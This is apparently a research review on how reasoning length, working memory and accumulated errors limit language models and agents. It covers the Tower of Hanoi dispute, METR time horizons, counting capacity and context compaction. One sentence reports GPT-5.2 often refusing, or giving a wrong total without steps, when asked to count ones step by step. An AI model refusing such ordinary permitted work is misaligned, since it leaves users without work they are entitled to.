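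The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but give the machine the same information at every step. Each written token can depend on only a few tokens of the prefix and a short summary, so when the chain of reasoning is short, most of a long input reaches the machine only through the summary. There are more possible inputs than summaries, so some inputs must share a summary. The machine then writes the same reasoning and answer for both inputs, so one of the answers is wrong.

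Some hard problems need less writing. If each of 1,000 rooms has a sign naming another room, following the signs ten times takes ten written tokens, and it would still take ten with a million rooms. The minimum number of tokens here depends on the number of steps, whereas in Majority it depends on the input length, because every symbol can affect the answer.

These results depend on the idealisation used. A BAPO can tell whether a string has an odd number of ones with a one-bit summary, so it needs no reasoning. But Tomlinson and colleagues cite a proof by Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) that a different idealised transformer needs reasoning in proportion to the string's length. The BAPO is also unrealistically powerful because nothing limits its calculations within the prefix. It could solve any yes-or-no problem by copying out the input once. Tomlinson and colleagues prevent this by requiring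 the BAPO to build its summary under the same bandwidth limits. The best methods they found then need about n tokens for Match3, n log n for Majority and n² for Reachability in a network of n points.

GPT-5.2 was also tested on the three problems, with sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems got larger. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 symbols in Majority, or about 80 to 90 per symbol, and still got about a quarter of the larger problems wrong.

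The theory predicts that reasoning length will grow in proportion to input size, but any model that works through its input item by item would also produce this pattern. Limiting the length of the written reasoning is a better test. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for exactly 50 or 100 words of working, accuracy on Match3 and Reachability fell as the inputs grew. With 200 words, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to size 101. A fixed word budget that is enough for small problems can therefore be too small for larger ones of the same kind.

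A model doesn't always use an easier method when one is available. When asked to count the ones step by step in its visible answer, GPT-5.2 often refused or gave a wrong total without writing out the steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long written reasoning concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. The player must move a stack of N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models from that year for the complete list of moves. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

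| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list, at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Each reasoning model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks and failed with nine. The models used more reasoning tokens as the number of disks increased, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. They then used fewer, although they mostly had plenty of budget left. This drop in tokens was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as signs of a fundamental limit on how far reasoning scales.

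Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply was meant as a joke and contained many mistakes. Some of its objections still hold. The list of moves for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failure at that size was certain. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, which is impossible with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed both the puzzles that exceeded the token limit and the unsolvable ones from a revised version.

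The output budget can't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, as Lawsen concedes in the revised text. Lawsen suggests instead that models end their answers before reaching the limit. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, so the models were making mistakes well before the list became long.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, but it is no evidence that they could have carried it out move by move, because writing a textbook program doesn't require keeping track of the disks for 32,767 moves.

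A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only 53% of puzzles with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Moves seem to be harder to get right in bigger puzzles.

A replication by the pseudonymous researcher Lisan al Galib, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, suggests a likely reason for both the shorter reasoning and the early mistakes. Above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped working through the individual steps and only stated the algorithm and listed the moves. That list doesn't record where the disks are, so the model has to work out each disk's current position from a growing number of earlier moves. On this reading, the reasoning got shorter because the model stopped writing down the state, which increased the memory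 load of each move. The observation covers only one model.

Later tests settled part of the dispute. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found no truncated answers, so the budget was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the puzzle in short stages, giving it the current position each time and requesting only the next few moves. The model still struggled from about eight disks. When two copies took turns, they struggled from four disks, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth.

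Splitting the solution into short stages makes each output shorter, but the model still has to make 255 correct moves with eight disks. Even 99.5% accuracy per move would give a success rate of only 28%. At each new stage, the model also has to work out how far the plan has got from the position alone, and a larger puzzle has more disks to consider.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi while keeping the number of disks at ten. The language model had to give only the first c moves, and the puzzle used random labels to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. This supports accumulation as a cause, but because the number of disks was fixed, the experiment can't show whether extra disks also make each move harder.

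Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, but had trouble with only four or five pairs when the boat held three. The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the hard cases were those with few permissible moves.

Models sometimes write longer reasoning on harder problems. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro solved block-stacking puzzles with reasoning that grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the tested models wrote roughly 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 6% between those two levels.

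### Irrelevant text makes reasoning shorter

Models can also write less for a reason unrelated to the problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, five models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first with only the problem in the prompt and then with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before it.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
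|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

Every model wrote less and solved fewer problems, but the two losses don't always go together. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning the most, by 74%, when it answered graduate-level science questions after one unrelated exchange, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more than usual on the olympiad problems after an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by two points.

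The models mainly did less checking after reaching an answer. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B reached its first candidate answer only about 10% sooner with the irrelevant text, but wrote half as much afterwards. To test whether the prompt was responsible, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them. Continuing from identical reasoning, the model finished within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with a clean prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in the prompt.

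A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write more both with and without the Shakespeare text, but the irrelevant text still halved the length of its reasoning. Forcing a further check worked better than asking for more effort, especially without the Shakespeare. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma 4's reasoning, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% without it. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two percentage points either way.

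Shorter reasoning explains only part of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until it wrote almost as much with 32,000 irrelevant tokens as without them. The irrelevant tokens still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, only slightly less than the drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before the training.

### When longer reasoning does harm

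Longer answers tend to be wrong more often, which is weak evidence that length causes errors. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, the number of reasoning tokens had a correlation of −0.58 with accuracy, mainly because harder puzzles led to longer reasoning.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, shows that a correlation across models can be misleading about how more reasoning affects each model. Among the ten models tested, those that wrote more reasoning tokens passed fewer tests, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high significantly improved five of the ten, made no clear difference to four and harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its 20 permitted steps.

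To show that length itself does harm, an experiment must vary how long a model reasons about the same question. Gema and colleagues did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) and found tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details in simple counting questions. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too much on how a problem was framed. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results show that extra reasoning can do harm but not how often it does.

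This kind of harm fits the idea that reasoning has a best length, as in the example with 60 updates. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a similar analysis by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls as errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often reached the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

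In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer over the best alternative fell. If that preference drops from 4 to 1, for example, the step scores 75%. The "reasoning horizon" is the step with the highest average score. They place it consistently 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even interfere.

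Their own figures are less consistent. Across three models and three tasks, the horizons range from 63% to 100% of the chain, and only three of the nine lie between 70% and 85%. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the chains had at most 16 steps. Deleting the later steps also makes the scores hard to interpret, because a low score may only mean that the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

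More importantly, the method measures how much a step influences the answer, not whether a longer chain lowers accuracy. A last step that repeats a settled result has little influence and does no harm. The result closest to harm came from Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence in the correct answer on logic problems rose when its reasoning contained an error. But its accuracy on those problems was 99%, so the written steps were at worst unnecessary.

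### Long reasoning in a short context

Written reasoning normally stays in the context until the model answers, so more steps also mean more text to read back. Erasing old working can prevent this buildup without losing anything needed. For example, the simulated computer of Schnabel and colleagues writes a new copy of its tape after every operation but needs only the latest one. Of the 100,000 tokens in the earlier example, about 100 are worth keeping at any time.

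PENCIL, a method that Yang, Srebro and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model to erase intermediate work once it has the result. Trained this way, a transformer with only 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens learned to solve Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The researchers also proved that, with erasing, the context needs to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not with its running time.

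Aghajohari and colleagues tested a similar idea on a pretrained reasoning model in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025). Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the context except for the question and a short passage from the end of the chunk. The model learned to put what it needed into that passage. It reasoned for up to 24,000 tokens in total and did at least as well as a model trained to keep all 24,000 in context.

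The model benefited from long reasoning without needing a long context, which is fairly direct evidence that working-memory load and reasoning length are separate limits. Keeping the old text in context gave similar accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the old text was harmful.

The Hanoi and Checkers Jumping experiments in *LEAD* go further and isolate every step. The model receives the solution strategy and the current position, and must give one move and the resulting position. The context does not grow from step to step, but an error in the written position carries into the next step, and the model has no record of earlier steps that would let it detect the error.

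Erasing works best when everything that still matters fits into a few tokens. To compute a majority, the model has to keep only one number, and to follow signs from room to room, it has to keep only the current room. In other tasks, the necessary information grows with length, so a short context can't hold it all. A branching proof requires a list of the conditions still to check, and a search for a route requires the places already visited. Serval's task of recognising repeated codes required every code so far.

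## What the length of an agentic task predicts about success

Step counts are hard to define for agents, because one agent may solve a problem in 10 actions and another in 200. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a person would need for it instead. Within one collection of software tasks, this measure predicts average success rates well. It predicts success much less reliably for any single task or for other kinds of work, and researchers can't tell from it whether load, distraction or accumulated errors cause the failures.

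### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, developed the best-known measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long humans take to complete tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

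METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks. They note that a task typically gets about four human attempts, but that 29% have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate.

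The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons come from the same curve, but an error in its shape affects one more than the other.

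### Horizons at the end of 2026

Horizons have grown from minutes to many hours within a few years, and the newest figures are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, citing The Information.

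| Model | 50% horizon | Reliability of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | well inside the range of the tasks |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | well inside the range of the tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | fewer tasks of this length |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | at the limit of the older task suite |
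| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | second-hand, without an interval |

The older suite had few tasks that the best models couldn't do, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Data on how long people take is also weakest for the long tasks. When METR (2026) released that suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

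The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of 5 to 28 hours, before allowing for other sources of error. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

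### Human time is neither step count nor load

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the problems.

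In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a running sum of 2,176 numbers with 80% success. A person taking five seconds per number would need about three hours, which is longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks. But the sum consists of thousands of easy steps, whereas success on a three-hour programming task may depend on a few difficult decisions.

METR's typical long task is to debug a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such a task has many dependent steps, but it also requires the agent to combine more information and leaves more old text in the context. The time a human needs rises with all three, so a lower success rate on longer tasks can't show which one is responsible.

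Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, then plotted it against human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

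METR's curve can't show this plateau because it assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary and tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fit. The curves predicted success better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures, mostly because they improved predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that nothing guarantees a steady relationship beyond the longest current tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

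### From a 50% horizon to 99% reliability

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into the horizon at a higher success rate. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

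probability of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and an eighth of the three-hour tasks. For 99% success, the task length is:

t = h × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145 × h

If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon between 5 and 57 minutes.

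The answer also depends on which curve is used. The table compares Ord's model with METR's logistic formula at two illustrative values of β, starting from 12 hours in each case.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 31 minutes |
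| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 minute |

The three curves agree at 50% by construction, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of ten. Observations near the 50% horizon are little help in choosing between them. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

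METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons. On that assumption, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, agents would complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time roughly two years after they first completed them 50% of the time.

### How well a constant failure rate fits

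Ord found that a constant failure rate explained METR's original results well, but left open whether it would hold for other tasks. The later analyses give two reasons to doubt that agents actually fail at a constant rate, even though a constant rate may describe their average success.

Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes should complete 91% of two-minute tasks but only 25% of half-hour tasks. But if the plateau in difficulty means that those tasks are about equally hard for models, the agent's success rate should hardly change between them.

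The other comes from repeated attempts at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, Ord's formula gives GPT-5 a success rate between 63% and 40%. If GPT-5 had that chance of success on every attempt, all six attempts at a task would have the same outcome on only 3–7% of the tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. A logistic curve based on how long tasks take humans predicts identical outcomes in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but the actual share was 83%.

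The same agent therefore has very different success rates on tasks that take humans the same amount of time. A mixture of half-lives would produce this pattern more naturally than a single half-life. For example, if an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, its 50% horizon across all of them is about three hours. The table compares this mixture with a single half-life of three hours.

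| | One half-life | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 58 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Success on six-hour tasks | 25% | 39% |

Here the single half-life overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. As with the CogniLoad puzzles, averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall with length, even if the agent never becomes more careful or recovers from a mistake.

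Nguyen and Fithian use similar reasoning in their fuller model, where tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty, and an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task. They didn't test Ord's formula directly, but their results favour a model with these differences over one in which human time and an agent's general ability alone determine the chance of success.

### Counting and long tasks

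A laboratory test might identify the limit that stops an agent, even if the time a task takes humans doesn't. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tries this by having models count identical items, such as a row of letters separated by commas. The task needs no knowledge, and each item changes the total, which isn't written anywhere in the list. The paper defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

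Dai and Fan tested 205 models. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit, then collapsed within a narrow range. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. In 77 models that could be tested with reasoning on and off, turning it on did not change the median capacity, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan explain that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the prompt, and identical items have no distinguishing feature to mark that place.

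Object tracking does offer landmarks. The model is given a history of swaps among four objects and must output their final positions. With reasoning off, models with higher counting capacity tended to follow longer histories (a correlation of 0.66 across 22 models). With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models improved, and the median model could follow a history 4.6 times as long. Written reasoning therefore reduced the load in tracking but not in counting.

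Counting capacity also correlated with METR's time horizons. This correlation may only reflect general capability, because newer and larger models do better on nearly everything. If a laboratory test and an agent benchmark each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A partial correlation removes the part of each score that general capability predicts and correlates what is left.

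Dai and Fan measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After they adjusted for it, the correlation between counting capacity and METR horizons was 0.74 across 24 models. Two other benchmarks had similarly strong raw correlations with counting capacity, but these fell to 0.07 and 0.30 after the same adjustment. They screened 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the METR result remained significant after they corrected for this.

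The adjustment depends on the quality of the index. Models from one company often share training methods, and a company that trains its models for long coding tasks may also improve their counting for some unrelated reason. Excluding the five Anthropic models, for example, lowered the correlation between object tracking and counting from 0.66 to 0.31.

Counting capacity may also add little to a forecast. When Dai and Fan predicted the horizons of models from companies they had left out, the index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. Resampling the models gave changes from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30, so the improvement could be due to chance.

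The two measures also grew at very different rates, which is another reason for caution. The median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold over the years the models appeared, while the longest horizons grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is uneven because the median includes many small models and the horizons come from the leading ones, but better counting can hardly explain more than a fraction of the growth in horizons. Agents can write down most of what they need, and Dai and Fan acknowledge that it is unclear why a capacity that notes don't improve should predict agents' success. They suggest that an agent must still combine its notes in a single pass when it rereads them, and that researchers could test this by varying the size of the log.

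A more direct test had two models count while holding a second task in mind, to see whether both tasks use the same capacity. Following a chain of references lowered Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual level. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%, but a control task lowered it by a similar amount, so the drop can't be attributed to the rule. No other combination had a clear effect, so the evidence for a shared limit is weak.

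### Running totals and tool use

Hou and colleagues compared their point-scoring puzzles with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software functions, including over several turns. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means the tests rank about 72% of model pairs in the same order.

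| Test of 18 models | Overall | Multi-turn | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals without written steps | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| The same puzzles with written steps | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Single arithmetic steps | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Models that kept more accurate running totals also tended to be better at calling functions. But accuracy on single sums, which need almost no tracking, correlated more strongly with all three leaderboard scores, so the correlation with running totals isn't evidence of a special link between state tracking and tool use. The data don't show that single sums are the better predictor, because the intervals for the differences between the correlations are wide and include zero.

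The output cap also distorts the comparison. Without the four models it cut off most often, running totals correlated slightly more strongly with the leaderboard than single sums did, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The higher correlations for puzzles with written steps make sense, because agents normally write down their work. However, most of the models solved all of these puzzles, so the test mainly separates the weak models from the rest and can't be used to predict which of the stronger ones would be better agents.

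To show that working-memory load causes agent failures, an experiment would have to vary the load and hold the rest of the task constant. For example, a programming task could spread five settings across a project, with the settings interacting in one version and independent in another. If the same model attempted both versions, and both had the same number of edits and amount of text, a lower success rate on the version with interacting settings would be hard to attribute to general capability.

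### Tasks of similar length with different results

OpenAI published figures from its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

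Under Ord's model, length alone could explain the gap between those two types of task only if the code took people about six times as long as the monitoring, since ln(0.25) / ln(0.79) is 5.9. The monitoring tasks may well be shorter, but a person can also check a training run by following a routine, whereas code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system. An agent's success rate on one type is a poor predictor of its success rate on the other unless somebody has compared tasks of equal length.

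The 46% success rate is also low for agents whose horizon on METR's tasks may be a full work week. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete 95% of three-hour tasks, while a 46% success rate implies a half-life of only 2.7 hours. The rise from 23% to 46% implies that the half-life slightly less than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate of one doubling every four months, it would have doubled almost twice. This calculation is rough, because staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved.

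Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Those estimates derive METR horizons from general capability scores, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But a factor of 33 is far larger than the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler allows for errors in human times, and the nature of the work probably explains much of the gap.

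METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas real projects depend on earlier conversations, unwritten conventions and familiarity with existing code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

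Models are particularly weak at judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. These are failures of quality, and adding more correct steps to a poor design would not fix them.

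### What repeated runs reveal about failures

An agent may fail because it loses track of the current state, follows irrelevant material, builds on an earlier mistake or starts with a bad plan. The final score is the same in each case. Labels based on notes about failed runs, like those of Sinha and colleagues, are uncertain because one failure can have several causes. For example, an agent that loses track of which file it has changed may repeat an edit, and the repeated edit may mislead it further.

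Repeated runs of the same task offer some independent evidence. An agent that makes occasional slips should succeed on some attempts and fail on others. It should fail almost every time if it always chooses the same bad plan, lacks a necessary skill or faces a step with too much load. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third, which suggests that stable differences between tasks matter more than random slips.

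Consistent failure doesn't rule out accumulated errors, though. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would almost certainly fail all six attempts at a 500-step task. Two tasks that each take a person two hours could require very different numbers of steps from an agent. A faulty task or scoring program would also produce the same result on every attempt.

Giving the model the correct state partway through a task can narrow down the cause of a failure. In Dai and Fan's object-tracking test, models could no longer say where the objects were when the history of swaps became too long, but they still reported the last swap correctly and could work from a state that the prompt supplied. They understood the task and could read the text, but they failed to keep the state up to date. In a coding task, an experimenter could replace an agent's notes with an accurate account of the project. If the agent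 then finished, lost state or an earlier error had probably caused the original failure. If it failed again at the same point, that step was probably too hard for it.

A user also learns more from a single trial when an agent's outcomes on the same task are consistent. Suppose an agent always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third, and succeeds on half of its attempts at the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%. After one attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is 83% if the first succeeded and 17% if it failed. If every attempt at every task were a coin toss, both figures would be 50%.

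## Which remedies relieve which limit

Remedies for long tasks can also help show why those tasks fail. If a model fails because its context contains too much, moving material out of it should help even when the number of steps stays the same. If it fails because small errors accumulate, repeating or checking each step should help even when the prompts stay the same. Both predictions hold in some experiments. Moving material out helps when a task combines many items and the model can still reach what it needs. Repeating and checking help when each step has a right answer that a vote or a program can identify. But most remedies change several things at once, and each remedy introduces its own errors.

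### What a summary loses

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary so the work can continue in a shorter context. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long runs rather than a last resort.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well an agent could finish a task from a summary of its earlier work. They chose 200 search, coding and office tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three. They stopped one successful run of each task partway through and had twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models' summaries, and 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

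Poor summaries may not explain the whole drop, because a continuation counted as a failure if it needed even one more action than the original run. The full histories averaged from 9,000 tokens for coding to 123,000 for office work, which current context windows can usually hold. The experiment therefore measures how much compaction hurts performance in runs that had little need of it.

The loss depended on where the agent's progress was stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished, averaged over the twelve models where there was a summary.

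| Share of the run completed | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, edited files but no summary | Coding, original files and no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A search agent's findings exist mainly in its history, so a later summary has more to preserve, and the agent has fewer actions left to find a lost fact again. A coding agent's edits remain in the project's files, which act as external notes. With those files alone, the agent still finished 58–72% of the tasks. The summary made little difference a quarter of the way through, but added about 14 points later.

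Chen and colleagues also compared the summaries used in failed runs with the original histories. When a summary left out something critical, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often than in other failed runs. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that ended too early (57%) than in runs that used up their actions (46%). For example, if a search agent has read that a film may date from 1987, it will look for the date again if the summary omits this, but may answer without checking if the summary gives 1987 as a fact.

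Part of the problem may be what developers request in compaction prompts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 of these prompts and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps, which the agent later can't tell apart from facts its tools established. The paper proposes deleting summary entries that contain no information from tool outputs or from the previous summary.

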